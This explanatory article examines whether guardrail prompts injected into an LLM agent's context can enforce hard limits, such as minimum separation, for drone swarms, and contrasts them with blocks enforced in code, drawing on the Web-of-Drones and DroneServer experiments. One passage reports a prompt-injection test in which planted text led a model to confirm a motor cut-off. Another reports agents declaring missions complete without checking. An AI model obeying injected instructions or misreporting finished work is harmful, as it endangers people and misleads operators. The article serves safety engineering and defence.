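# Guardrail prompts for LLM agents that control drones and other vehicles: can injected text enforce a hard safety limit?

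## What is an LLM-controlled vehicle, and what makes a limit hard?

An LLM-controlled vehicle is a drone, ground robot or underwater vehicle whose commands come from a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Ordinary software reads some of that output as commands for the vehicle. For example, a person types "survey the field and come back", and the model works out which drone should go where and in what order.

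The text that the model reads usually includes safety instructions. Some systems also add short warnings, called guardrail prompts, during a run when ordinary code detects a problem, such as an attempt to end the mission with drones still in the air. Guardrail prompts take little effort to write and require no knowledge of control engineering, so it is tempting to use them for everything, including keeping two aircraft from colliding.

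LLM-controlled vehicles vary in how much the model decides. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) describes a cautious design in which the model only turns an operator's speech into structured data, and conventional planning algorithms do the rest. In *PEACE* (2026), an LLM writes the mission plan once, before the flight. In *UAVGENT* (2026), it periodically compares the swarm's behaviour with the user's intent and adjusts the goals, while a conventional controller keeps the swarm stable between these checks. The model has a larger role in an LLM agent, where ordinary code runs it in a loop, carries out each action it requests and returns the result. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026) uses an agent for an underwater vehicle, with a human operator who can approve or edit each request. Guardrail prompts require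 an agent because they are injected while the loop is running.

### From a sentence to the motors

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a system called DroneServer in enough detail to trace a single command through every stage. Suppose the user types "fly 10 metres north, then land".

The agent program is the ordinary code around the model. It first builds the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. The context contains the core prompt (fixed instructions from the start of the run), the user's request, descriptions of the tools (functions the model can request), and a record of every request and result so far. DroneServer offers 98 tools, and their descriptions take up about 23,000 tokens (word fragments) of each context. The model keeps no information between turns outside the context, so it does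 not have the drone's position unless the context includes it.

The model's reply is a tool call, structured text that names a function and its arguments, here move, north, 10 metres. The agent program passes the request to a server, which checks it and translates it into MAVLink, the message format that the two main open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, accept. ArduPilot's *Copter Commands in Guided Mode* lists the message for this kind of move. One number selects coordinates relative to the vehicle's current position, another makes the autopilot use only the position fields, and the first position field holds a 10. The message has no field for the purpose of the move or the positions of other drones.

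The autopilot is the software on the vehicle that stabilises it and carries out such commands. PX4's documentation describes an estimator that combines sensor readings into a best estimate of the vehicle's state. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows a chain of controllers that then turns the distance from the target into a desired velocity, the velocity error into a desired acceleration and so a tilt and thrust, and the tilt error into a desired rotation rate. Finally, a mixer converts the result into a command for each motor. ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control* describes a similar path from flight mode to motor output.

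| Layer | What it does | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads the context, writes a tool call or message | One turn per 0.6 to 3.1 seconds (medians for different models), with no upper bound (Ramos Silva and Burke) |
| Server checks | Accept or refuse one command | 0.12 milliseconds at the median (Ramos Silva and Burke) |
| Autopilot control loop | Corrects attitude, updates the motors | 400 times a second on a Pixhawk flight-control board (ArduPilot) |
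| Motion sensors | Measure rotation and acceleration | 1,000 samples a second, published 250 times a second (PX4) |

At these rates, the autopilot completes between 240 and 1,240 control cycles during one median turn of the model. It also treats a lack of new commands as a fault. ArduPilot stops a copter that has been flying on velocity commands if three seconds pass without a new one, and PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* requires an outside controller to send a signal twice a second or a failsafe takes over. Even the fastest model in the table is too slow to maintain PX4's signal on its own, so code between the model and the autopilot has to send it. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026), a survey, lists this mismatch between slow planning and fast response as an open design problem.

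After the command is sent, the server returns a line of text, the agent program adds it to the context, and the model takes another turn. That line may confirm only that the autopilot accepted the command. DroneServer's movement tool, for example, returned "success" at that point, before the aircraft had moved. Models that sent their next command without checking the aircraft's progress accounted for 20 failed flights, the largest class of failures in the study.

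### Minimum separation

A hard limit is a condition on the physical state that must hold at every moment, whatever the model outputs. For a swarm the obvious one is minimum separation, the smallest distance allowed between two vehicles. Write $p_i(t)$ for the position of the centre of vehicle $i$ at time $t$, and $d_{\min}$ for the allowed distance. Then

$$\lVert p_i(t) - p_j(t) \rVert \ge d_{\min} \quad \text{for all times } t \text{ and all pairs } i \ne j.$$

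A swarm of $N$ vehicles has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so ten drones have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. The swarm breaks the limit if any pair comes too close, even for an instant, and keeping a safe distance afterwards does not undo the violation. Moving one drone out of ten changes its distance to the other nine, so whether "10 metres north" is a safe command depends on where those nine are and where they are heading.

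Control software usually applies the inequality only at sampled times. *Distributed Estimation, Control and Coordination of Quadcopter Swarm Robots* (2021) imposes it at each time step, with 0.3 m between the centres of small indoor quadcopters, which is wide enough to absorb some error in following the planned path. The safe distance also depends on direction, because a quadcopter pushes air down onto whatever flies below it. *Downwash-Aware Trajectory Planning for Large Quadrotor Teams* (2017) reports test flights to find a safe vertical gap, with one quadrotor directly above another, and uses 0.3 m. *High-Speed Motion Planning for Aerial Swarms in Unknown and Cluttered Environments* (2024) uses wider margins. Its drones have a radius of only 7 cm, but the planner gives them a collision radius of 0.3 m and a vertical offset of 0.6 m.

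Drones are spaced farther apart outdoors. Inavate's *How closely can you fly drones to each other?* quotes a light-show operator who keeps drones 1.5 to 3 m apart. The *Safety Check panel* in Skybrush's light-show design software measures distance from centre to centre, and its manual warns that a 3 m limit leaves less than 2 m of clearance between drones with 450 mm arms. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) uses 5 m spacing in its simulated formation flights.

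Crewed aviation uses larger distances. *Safe separation defined*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, gives a working definition of "well clear" between a small drone and a crewed aircraft as 2,000 feet (about 610 m) horizontally and 250 feet (76 m) vertically. For aircraft under radar control in the United States, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) in many areas around airports, 5 for most en-route traffic and 10 at the highest altitudes, with 2.5 allowed on final approach under certain conditions. With a single radar, the minimum rises from 3 to 5 miles once the aircraft is 40 miles from the antenna, so the limit depends on the radar as well as the aircraft. Vertical distance can replace horizontal distance, and FLYING's *Separation standards* gives the usual figure as 1,000 feet, so the forbidden zone around an airliner is shaped like a flat disc.

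There is less guidance on collisions between drones. ASTM, a standards body, updated its detect-and-avoid standard in May 2025. The standard defines a metric for drone-to-drone collisions but leaves the thresholds to future work.

### Never, eventually, and not finished until

Minimum separation is one of several kinds of requirement, and the kind affects what a guardrail prompt can do. Iannoli and colleagues' pass criteria for an area-survey mission include three kinds. The drones must not collide (a "never" requirement), they must reach their assigned positions (an "eventually" requirement), and they must all have landed and switched off their motors before the mission counts as finished (a "not finished until" requirement).

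Computer scientists call a requirement that something never happen a safety property, and a requirement that something eventually happen a liveness, or progress, property. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) illustrates the difference with a hospital delivery robot that has met an unexpected notice. Safety concerns whether the robot's route and movements are physically acceptable, while liveness concerns whether it can still do anything useful, perhaps by asking for a new decision.

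A safety violation happens at a definite moment and can't be undone afterward. A progress requirement with no deadline never fails at any particular moment, because the drone may still reach its goal. In practice the battery sets a deadline, but until then there is time to notice that the drone has stopped making progress and try again.

The termination requirement is formally a safety requirement because it forbids an event, ending the run with drones airborne. It is unusual because the agent program itself controls whether that event happens. The program can refuse to end the run and let the drones hover while the model gets another turn, but it has no such pause when two aircraft are on converging paths.

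Safety can also conflict with progress. Ten drones that never take off can keep their minimum separation, but they make no progress on the mission. A system that enforces limits by refusing commands needs a way to get the mission moving again, and text does seem to help with this. DroneServer returns each refusal with the rule involved and a suggested remedy. Among routine missions in which it had refused at least one command under such a rule, Ramos Silva and Burke found that 10 of 12 succeeded on ArduPilot and 12 of 15 on PX4.

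### Changing the odds and removing the option

At each step a language model computes a score $z_k$ for every possible next token $k$, given the context $c$. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws one:

$$P(k \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_k(c)/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_m(c)/T}}$$

Here $T$, the temperature, sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. A tool call is a series of such draws, so the same request can lead to different commands. Iannoli and colleagues ran every mission ten times from identical starting conditions, with the model as the only source of variation. In many cases, some runs succeeded while others failed.

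Adding a sentence to the context $c$ changes the scores, perhaps enormously. But an exponential is never zero, so in this formula no sentence makes a command impossible. Many real systems discard the least likely tokens, and at a temperature of zero the program always takes the most likely one. A dangerous command may then have a probability of exactly zero in a particular context. But nobody can list the contexts for which that is true, and the context changes with every new line of telemetry.

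Even a small risk per decision also becomes large over many decisions. If a model issues a dangerous command with probability $q$ at each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous command in $n$ decisions is $1-(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is one in a thousand, the chance over a thousand decisions is about 63%.

A block is code that compares each requested action with a rule and carries it out only if it passes. Even if the model produces a forbidden command nine times in ten, the vehicle never receives it, provided that the rule is right, the code has correct data and no other route leads to the vehicle. These conditions can fail. For example, DroneServer's geofence (a boundary that the aircraft may not cross) covers only two dimensions, and it does not check commands from other MAVLink programs.

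Both mechanisms appear in the same experiments. In 110 simulated trials, Ramos Silva and Burke ordered models to fly to a point 50 km away, outside the fence. The models declined in 48 trials and issued the command in the other 62, and the server rejected it every time. For destructive commands such as cutting the motors, the server had a softer safeguard. It sent the model an "are you sure?" message with a one-time code and instructions not to confirm a request that came from text the model was reading. The test then planted such a request in the model's input. With its reasoning mode off, Grok 4.20 returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, while the simulated aircraft was on the ground. With reasoning on, it refused every time. The message's effect therefore depended on a model setting, while the fence held for every model that issued the out-of-bounds command.

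*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) compares a setup that has an enforced gate between the model and the robots with three that don't. The gate caught all eight faults that the experimenters injected. Without it, all eight faulty steps were sent, and six moved a robot. Because there were only eight faults, the paper's interval for the gate's detection rate is wide, from 68% to 100%.

Refusing commands is still not enough to ensure minimum separation. After a refusal, the vehicle keeps doing what it was doing before, so two drones already on a collision course will stay on it. Ramos Silva and Burke note that their own server's checks limit the time needed to refuse a command, not the time needed to stop an aircraft.

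### Where a limit can sit

A designer can put a limit in three places: in the model's context, between the model and the vehicle, or on the vehicle. A limit in the context is a sentence in the core prompt or a guardrail prompt, and it affects the vehicle only through the model's next output.

Code between the model and the vehicle receives each command before the vehicle does. An external monitor checks proposed actions against rules and can block them, as the validation service in *PEACE* does for every motion command. A safety filter changes a command only as much as needed to keep the vehicle within the limit. *SwarmGPT* (2024) uses one to make an LLM's drone choreography collision-free. Designers can also do the checking before take-off. According to Skybrush, show drones normally fly fixed, prechecked paths and have no collision avoidance in the air.

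A limit enforced on the vehicle runs at the autopilot's update rate and keeps working if the network fails. For example, PX4's position controller caps the horizontal velocity it commands, whatever the source of the target. A minimum separation between vehicles is harder to enforce there than a speed cap, because an autopilot has the positions of nearby vehicles only if they broadcast them or it can sense them.

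The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) argues that robots' hard constraints, such as collision avoidance, must be enforced "regardless of language intent". Iannoli and colleagues' Web-of-Drones system nevertheless gives the model its minimum safety distance as text in the core prompt.

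## What triggers a guardrail prompt, and what happens next?

The minimum distance is one rule in a core prompt several pages long. Iannoli's *Autonomous Control of Drone Swarms Using AI Agents* (2026), a master's thesis at the University of Bologna, prints that prompt in full. The thesis covers the same Web-of-Drones system as the paper by Iannoli and colleagues, and together they show which rules the system checks in code and which appear only as text.

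The system has three layers. In the bottom layer, a small program called a servient represents each drone. It publishes a machine-readable list of what the drone can report (position, flight mode, battery) and what it can do (arm, take off, go to a point, land). The list follows a standard for describing devices called the Web of Things, which gives the system its name. In the middle layer, a gateway gives the model a few general tools, such as "read a property" and "call an action", and forwards each request to the right servient. The top layer is the agent program, which Iannoli and colleagues call the Agent Core.

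No one supervises the run. The user types one request, and the agent continues until it reaches the goal, finds the mission infeasible or runs out of time.

### Three prompts with different lifetimes

The Agent Core loads the core prompt at startup and leaves it unchanged for the whole run. Models with more than 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) get a long version that lists the tools, gives the order of mission steps from planning to verified landing, and ends with a reminder that drones in "GUIDED" mode are still flying. Smaller models get an eleven-step recipe with examples of correct tool calls. Qwen3 8B was the only smaller model tested.

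The user prompt describes the mission, and the Agent Core adds it once per run. In the area-coverage mission, for example, it is a request to arm all the drones, take off to 50 m, cover a 400 by 300 m rectangle from altitudes between 10 and 50 m, "be careful about collisions", and land.

Iannoli and colleagues wrote the guardrail prompts in response to failures that recurred in early deployments and simulations. The thesis describes the prompts but does not quote them. They restate requirements such as collision avoidance, verified landing and disarming, and they contain no plan for the task.

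Once injected, a guardrail prompt probably stays in the context for the rest of the run, as the other two do, but each new tool result pushes it further from the end.

A guardrail prompt therefore mostly repeats what the core prompt already contains. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, a 2026 paper on a software-writing agent called OpenDev, gives a practical reason for this repetition. OpenDev's developers first put all their instructions in the opening prompt, but in sessions of more than 30 tool calls the agent reliably failed by stopping early, exploring in loops or not recovering from errors. They report that adding short reminders just before the model's next turn resolved each of these failures.

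### Completion without a check

The first trigger in the Web-of-Drones system fires when the model treats a task as complete without verifying that it is. This mistake is easy to make because, as with DroneServer, the reply to a "go to" request only acknowledges the request, and the model must check the drone's position later to see whether it arrived.

Code can't directly check what the model has assumed, but it can check the list of tool calls. If the last command to a drone was "go to", and no later call has read that drone's position, the model has no basis for reporting an arrival. This test doesn't check whether the model interpreted the position correctly, so a model that reads ten positions, overlooks a drone 40 m short of its target and reports success would pass.

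The injected text is an instruction to re-evaluate the system's state and complete any missing steps. The model can follow it by reading the positions. It can also send a new command first, or announce success again.

### Repeated calls without progress

The second trigger is a stall, which Iannoli and colleagues describe as repeated tool calls that make no progress. The simplest detector compares the latest call with earlier ones. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) prints the reminder that its agent program injects when the agent repeats a call. It begins "You have called", followed by the tool's name, the words "with the SAME arguments", and a count. If the call also keeps failing, the reminder includes advice to step back and reconsider the plan.

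To detect a stuck model, a drone system has to compare the results of calls as well as the calls themselves. The core prompt contains an instruction to read positions repeatedly until every drone has reached its destination, so a model that is correctly waiting for a slow drone makes the same calls as one that is stuck. The positions change only in the first case. The system also has optional helper tools that avoid this problem. One of them, "wait until arrived", does the repeated checking in code, so the model makes a single call.

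After a stall reminder, the model may try something else or make the same call again. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes ToolPulse, which detects repetition, cycles and persistent failure in coding agents. The paper compares four ways of helping the agent after ToolPulse detects a problem, and in all four the agent still makes the next decision.

### Ending with drones in the air

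The third trigger fires when the model tries to end the run while a drone is airborne or armed (its motors are enabled). This is the easiest of the three to detect. Under the core prompt, the model is to use only tool calls during the mission and write one text message at the end, so a reply without a tool call is an attempt to finish. OpenDev uses the same convention. The servients also publish each drone's flight mode and whether it is armed, so code can check for a completed landing without interpreting any language.

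The injected text directs the model back to landing and disarming the drones. The model may then land them, send them somewhere else or try again to end the run. The agent program can refuse to end the run, but its designers have to decide how many times it should refuse. OpenDev injects its reminder about unfinished tasks at most twice and then lets the agent finish. Its developers added such limits because some reminders had appeared on every turn and the agent got stuck responding to them.

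Giving up after two reminders is reasonable when the result is unfinished software. With drones, it could leave aircraft hovering with no one in charge. Iannoli and colleagues do not give a limit on reminders for their guardrail, but some of their test runs ended before every drone had landed and disarmed, so it did not always keep the run going until the drones were safe.

### One run, step by step

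The pseudocode below follows the published description. The order of the checks and the exact stall test are assumptions.

```
context = core prompt + user prompt
repeat until time runs out:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply contains a tool call:
        result = gateway(tool call)       # code checks the arguments
        add result to context
        if calls repeat and results do not change:
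            add stall guardrail to context
    else:                                 # the model is trying to finish
        if no state read since last command:
            add verification guardrail to context
        if any drone is airborne or armed:
            add landing guardrail to context
        if neither guardrail was added:
            stop
```

The program tests for a stall after the gateway has forwarded a command to the drone, and it runs the other two tests only when the model tries to finish. A guardrail prompt can therefore change the next command but cannot stop one already sent.

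In the coverage mission with ten drones, the model lists the drones, gets ten target points from a planning tool, arms the drones, has them climb to 50 m and sends them to their targets. The gateway acknowledges every command. The model then writes that the mission is complete. This reply contains no tool call, so the program runs its final checks. It finds that the model has not read any positions since its last command and that all ten drones are still armed. It adds both guardrails, which together might read "Ten drones are still armed. Check their positions and land them before finishing."

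The model now reads the positions and finds that two drones are still on their way. It reads them several more times, and the stall guardrail does not fire because the positions keep changing. When all ten have arrived, the model sends the whole swarm home with one command. It checks again, sees nine drones disarmed and tries to end the run. The program finds the tenth still armed and injects the landing guardrail a second time. The model waits, checks once more and ends the run with every drone on the ground.

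The guardrails were useful here, since without them the run would have ended with ten drones in the air. But if drones 4 and 7 had passed within 2 m of each other on the way home, the program would have injected nothing, because every call was valid, the positions kept changing and the model was not trying to finish.

### Corrective re-prompting and AgentTether

Researchers fed errors back to models as text before guardrail prompts for drones existed. *Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-Prompting* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) used this method to repair household plans. The program stored preconditions for each action, such as a character needing a free hand to pick something up. When the model proposed an action whose preconditions were not met, the program put the error into a new prompt and the model proposed a correction.

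The longer version of the work, *CAPE* (2022), tests this on 100 household tasks in seven simulated scenes. Without feedback, 72.5% of the plans were executable. Trying the model's other suggestions in turn raised the share to 76.4%, and a message saying only that the task had failed raised it to 97.6%. Naming the violated precondition added less than a percentage point, but it reduced the average number of corrections from 1.08 to 0.72.

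*CAPE* also compares re-prompting with SayCan, a planner that scores each available action by the probability a language model assigns it and whether it is currently possible. With perfect information about what was possible, SayCan never chose an impossible action, so all of its plans were executable. Re-prompting with the cause of the error did not remove every impossible action, but human raters judged 43% of its plans correct, against only 29% of SayCan's. Errors have mild consequences in the simulation, where an action with an unmet precondition simply does not happen. A drone, however, can execute a "go to" command that puts it on a collision course.

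*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, corrects an agent while it is working. It starts from failed runs on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a bank. It diagnoses the failure, writes guidance and puts it at the start of the next attempt. Of 173 reruns, 99% followed the guidance at first, 71% were still following it by the fifth tool call, and about half or less were from the thirteenth. A rerun that broke one directive counted as not following the guidance from then on. The directives were about things like which banking tools to use, so the percentages don't carry over to drones, but the decline is a reason to inject text during a run and not only at the start.

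AgentTether can intervene in two ways. After a tool call, it can append a correction to the result before the model reads it. When the model writes a text reply that would take the run off course or end it too early, AgentTether can inject a synthetic user message, which is text the program writes but labels as if the user had typed it, and the model then gets another turn. The second method closely resembles the Web-of-Drones landing guardrail. OpenDev also labels its reminders as user messages, because its developers saw the model comply more often than with the "system" label normally used for standing instructions.

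These corrections helped most on the banking tasks. With them, AgentTether repaired 49 of 83 failed tasks, compared with 39 when the agent had only the guidance given at the start. It repaired 13 tasks that it hadn't repaired with the starting guidance alone, but failed on 3 that it had. On the airline tasks, adding the corrections gained two repairs and lost two.

In the 13 banking tasks gained, every logged correction was attached to a tool result, so those gains are not evidence that synthetic user messages help. The three lost tasks averaged 29 corrections each, compared with 11 in the tasks gained. Zhao and colleagues found that repeated warnings around a necessary action could make the agent revise its plan instead of acting. A drone designer therefore can't assume that more reminders make a system safer.

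### Separation as advice

The three Web-of-Drones triggers depend on whether the model has checked the state, whether its calls are making progress, and whether the drones have landed. None of them measures the distance between drones. According to Iannoli's thesis, the Agent Core injects guardrails only after execution failures or attempts to finish early. The injected text may include a reminder to avoid collisions, but it would arrive because the model had stalled or tried to finish early, however close the drones were.

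The system has the data for a distance trigger. Each servient publishes its drone's position, so the Agent Core could calculate all 45 distances between ten drones. Instead, the core prompt covers separation in a section headed "Collision avoidance - critical", which defines a collision as two flying drones within 1 m of each other both horizontally and vertically. Its instructions are to "Assign different altitudes to drones (at least 5m apart) when paths may cross", to move drones separately if they have to pass through the same area, and to use planning tools when available.

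The coverage mission allows altitudes from 10 to 50 m. The number of levels 5 m apart that fit in this band is

$$\frac{50-10}{5}+1 = 9,$$

namely 10, 15, 20 and so on up to 50 m. The swarm has ten drones. If each had its own level, the widest equal spacing would be $40/9 \approx 4.4$ m, so however the model arranges them, at least two drones will be less than 5 m apart vertically.

The model can still follow the long core prompt, because it requires different altitudes only when paths may cross, so two drones on opposite sides of the field could share an altitude. But the model must work out which of the 45 pairs have paths that may cross and assign altitudes to match. None of the listed tools checks this. The short prompt for small models omits the condition and requires at least 5 m of altitude separation between drones. Ten drones flying at once cannot meet that requirement in the coverage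 mission.

Other instructions make the advice harder to follow. The user prompt has every drone take off to 50 m, so all ten start at the top of the band. The coverage planner also tends to put them at the same altitude. It divides the area into cells and calculates how high a drone must fly for its camera to see a whole cell:

$$a = \frac{r_{\text{cell}}}{\tan(\text{FOV}/2)}$$

Here $r_{\text{cell}}$ is half the diagonal of the cell and FOV is the camera's angle of view. Suppose the planner uses a four-by-three grid of 100 m squares and the cameras have a 90-degree view. Each drone would need to fly at 71 m, so the planner would reduce every altitude to the 50 m maximum. The target points are at least 100 m apart, so the drones are safe once they arrive. They could collide on the way there or back unless the model chooses different altitudes itself or moves the drones one at a time. Moving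 them one at a time takes more tool calls, but the first principle in the core prompt is to minimise tool calls and command drones in bulk.

The formation mission has no altitude band, so ten levels would fit, for example from 50 to 95 m. But under the core prompt, a drone has arrived when it is within 10 m of its target, and the positions in the formation are only 5 m apart. Two neighbouring drones could therefore both count as having arrived while occupying the same spot.

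### "Constrain or halt"

Iannoli and colleagues write in their architecture description that runtime guardrails "constrain or halt interactions in response to invalid requests or unsafe conditions". The guardrails in their implementation section are weaker. They are short text instructions to re-check the state and finish the missing steps, so the closest a guardrail comes to halting anything is when the agent program does not end the run.

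The phrase fits the system's code checks better. The gateway checks the arguments of each tool call against a schema, a formal description of what they must look like, and rejects incomplete or malformed calls. The servient then runs its own checks. For instance, it requires a takeoff altitude above zero and switches the drone to the right flight mode before takeoff.

In the irrigation mission, drones collect readings from humidity sensors on the ground, and one of the system's code checks calculates whether the drone is within the sensor's range. If it isn't, the sensor returns an error instead of a reading. The two documents describe no similar check to enforce a minimum distance between two drones.

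The published schema for "go to" requires a numeric latitude, longitude and altitude. The gateway also accepts one set of arguments for several drones at once, so a single call that sends all ten drones to the same point would satisfy the schema.

| Rule | Where it is | If the model breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments have the right names and types | Gateway code | The gateway rejects the call |
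| Takeoff altitude is above zero | Servient code | The servient rejects the command |
| Drone is within range of the sensor | Sensor code | The sensor returns an error and no reading |
| All drones land and disarm before the run ends | Core prompt, with a guardrail prompt | The model gets a reminder and another turn |
| Altitudes differ by 5 m when paths may cross | Core prompt | No listed trigger fires |

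The agent program OpenDev uses both reminders and blocks that no prompt can override. Users can install scripts that run before a tool call, and the program blocks the call if a script returns a particular code. The Web-of-Drones system could use the same mechanism to calculate distances before each "go to" command, although this check would not cover what happens later in the flight. Iannoli's thesis lists runtime monitors, formally specified guardrails and standard emergency behaviours as future work.

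## What happened when guardrail prompts were used on a simulated drone swarm?

Iannoli tested the Web-of-Drones system in ArduPilot's software-in-the-loop simulator, which runs the real autopilot code on simulated aircraft. Each run used ten multirotor drones in clear, stable weather. Six models attempted four missions ten times each, for a total of 240 runs. The guardrail prompts were active throughout.

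GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are large models. Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Haiku 4.5 are lighter and reply quickly, and Qwen3 8B is small enough to run on a good desktop computer. Qwen3 8B had the shorter core prompt, and only some models had the optional helper tools, so a difference between two models' results may partly reflect their tools.

### Four missions and their pass criteria

Two of the missions are versions of the same area survey. In the first, the model can call the coverage planner. In the second, Iannoli replaced the planner with a description of its method in the user prompt, so the model had to do the geometry itself. The formation mission is to arrange the drones in a star. In the irrigation mission, drones collect readings from three humidity sensors and one temperature sensor, and the model decides whether to water the crops.

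Each run was scored as a pass or a fail. A drone counted as landed if, when the run ended, it was in a landing or return mode and its motors were disarmed.

| Mission | Task | Landing | Does a collision fail the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey with planner | Drones reach every planned point | All drones that flew | Yes |
| Survey without planner | At least one drone takes off and later lands inside the area | Only that one drone | Yes |
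| Formation | Final positions form a star | All drones that flew | Yes |
| Irrigation | All four readings collected, and irrigation started only when required | All drones that flew | Not among the criteria |

The survey without the planner is much easier to pass than the survey with it. Without the planner, a run passes if one of the ten drones lands in the right place and nothing collides, even if the other nine are still in the air at the end.

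### Success rates

| Model | Survey with planner | Survey without planner | Formation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| GLM-4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Marginal | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Each run accounts for ten percentage points in the table. Claude's survey figures are derived from the thesis, which says that Claude succeeded once without the planner and that its success rate was 10 points higher with the planner. Iannoli describes Qwen3 8B as only marginally capable of the survey with the planner.

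GLM-4.7 was the most consistent model, but it failed half of its formation runs. Across all six models, 15 of the 60 formation runs passed.

The two surveys compare a method written as code with the same method described in text. Grok passed seven times with the code and never with the description, even though the second test was easier to pass. GLM passed three fewer times with the description, and Claude one fewer, while DeepSeek's pass rate did not change.

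GPT-5.2 went the other way, rising from two passes with the planner to ten without it. Iannoli attributes this to an error-prone interaction with the planning tool. That may be part of the reason, but the change in pass criteria could account for the whole difference. In several of its failed runs with the planner, GPT-5.2 brought the drones to their planned points but did not land and disarm them all. Without the planner, one landed drone would have been enough to pass.

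The irrigation mission tests whether a model applies a numerical rule in its context. The user prompt tells the model to irrigate if average humidity is at most 57% or average temperature is at least 30 °C, and otherwise not to. There is no time pressure, because nothing moves while the model decides. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each collected all the readings in nine out of ten runs, but each made the correct decision in only four. The condition was true in about half the runs with complete data, so a program that always irrigated would have done about as well. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate when it shouldn't have, while DeepSeek tended not to irrigate when it should have. GLM-4.7 decided correctly in all ten runs, so the task was possible.

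Given the readings, a single comparison in code would have applied this rule correctly every time. Checking minimum separation also means comparing a measured number with a threshold, but a model would have to do it for 45 pairs of moving drones.

Iannoli found no clear relationship between the number of tokens a model used and its success rate. In the formation mission, GLM-4.7 used far fewer tokens per successful run than GPT-5.2 and passed only one run fewer. The planner saved time for most models. For example, GLM-4.7's successful surveys took about 250 seconds with the planner and 351 without it.

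### Safe positions, unsafe paths

In the formation mission, a planning tool calculates ten positions in a star, with 5 m between drones, and then decides which drone goes to which position. Such a tool would normally keep the flights short. Iannoli set it to do the opposite, in order to test collision avoidance. If drone $i$ starts at $s_i$ and the positions are $g_1, \dots, g_{10}$, the tool chose the assignment $\sigma$ that maximises the total distance

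$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \lVert s_i - g_{\sigma(i)} \rVert.$$

Long flights give drones more chances to meet, but there is also a geometric reason why this choice produces crossing paths. Suppose that, seen from above, drone 1's straight path to $g_1$ crosses drone 2's path to $g_2$ at a point $X$. Splitting each path at $X$ and applying the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert s_1 - g_1 \rVert + \lVert s_2 - g_2 \rVert \ge \lVert s_1 - g_2 \rVert + \lVert s_2 - g_1 \rVert.$$

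Two crossing paths are at least as long in total as the paths the drones would have if they swapped destinations. A tool that minimises total distance therefore tends to remove crossings, and one that maximises it tends to create them.

The model had no warning of this. The core prompt recommends the planning tool as a way to prevent collisions, because it "outputs safe, non-overlapping positions". This is a statement about where the drones end up. For example, take two drones at the bottom corners of a 20 m square, each flying to the opposite top corner at the same speed and altitude. When each has completed a fraction $f$ of its flight, the distance between them in metres is

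$$d(f) = 20\,\lvert 1 - 2f \rvert.$$

The two drones start and end 20 m apart, so both sets of positions are safe, but halfway through, the distance between them is zero.

A model could have avoided these collisions by following the core prompt's advice on crossing paths, but a model that took the word "safe" to cover the whole flight would have had no reason to follow it. The user prompt for this mission sends all the drones up to 50 m and doesn't mention collisions, whereas the survey prompts ask the model to be careful about them. Iannoli does not report what altitudes the models chose or whether they moved the drones together, so it is unclear how much the misleading description contributed to the collisions.

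GPT-5.2 had three collisions over its ten formation runs, and GLM-4.7 had two. Any collision fails a run, so GPT-5.2's three must have happened in the four runs it failed. Iannoli writes that GLM had fewer collisions "across all successful runs", but a successful run can't have any, so the comparison presumably refers to all ten runs. Qwen3 8B had substantially more collisions than any other model, which Iannoli attributes to its size. Grok and Claude rarely collided. Iannoli does not discuss DeepSeek's count in the text.

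The low counts for Grok and Claude are not good evidence that they kept drones apart, because drones that don't complete their flights have fewer chances to collide. Neither model passed any formation runs, and Iannoli attributes their failures mainly to planning errors, execution errors and unfinished missions.

For comparison, ten simulated drones in *SkySim* (2026) swapped places through a shared centre and reached their targets safely, with code steering them around one another.

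The Web-of-Drones collisions happened under a deliberately bad assignment, so they don't show how often to expect collisions in ordinary use. But a hard limit has to hold for bad assignments too, and here it failed even with the two best models. No trigger measures distance, so the failure is better evidence about the core prompt than about guardrail prompts.

### Collisions and near misses

Counting collisions also misses most of the times drones came too close. The thesis gives no scoring threshold other than the core prompt's 1 m, so a run in which two drones passed 1.5 m apart would count as collision-free.

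The square from the earlier example gives an idea of how many near misses there might be for each collision. Suppose one drone lags the other by $\delta$ metres on its path, so that they no longer reach the centre together. The smallest distance between them is then $\delta/\sqrt{2}$, which is less than 1 m if the lag is under about 1.4 m, and less than 5 m if it is under about 7.1 m. If all lags up to some larger value are equally likely, the drones come within 5 m five times as often as within 1 m.

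Real flights are more complicated than this, and the ratio in the experiments could have been quite different. But it is unknown whether the models followed the 5 m altitude advice. A model could have ignored it, sent all ten drones across at 50 m and passed because the drones happened to cross at different times. To find out, Iannoli would have needed to record the smallest distance between each pair of drones and the altitudes that the model assigned to those with crossing paths.

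### Drones left in the air

Landing is a better test of the guardrail prompts because one of the triggers is meant for landing. Even so, some runs ended without a complete landing.

The clearest case of failing to land and disarm is GPT-5.2's survey with the planner, which passed only two runs. Iannoli reports that the model frequently left this step undone after the drones reached the planned points. Grok completed the survey task in all ten runs but didn't finish the landing in three of them. In the irrigation mission, GLM, Grok, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek made the correct decision in a total of 25 runs, but 4 of those runs failed because not every drone had landed and disarmed.

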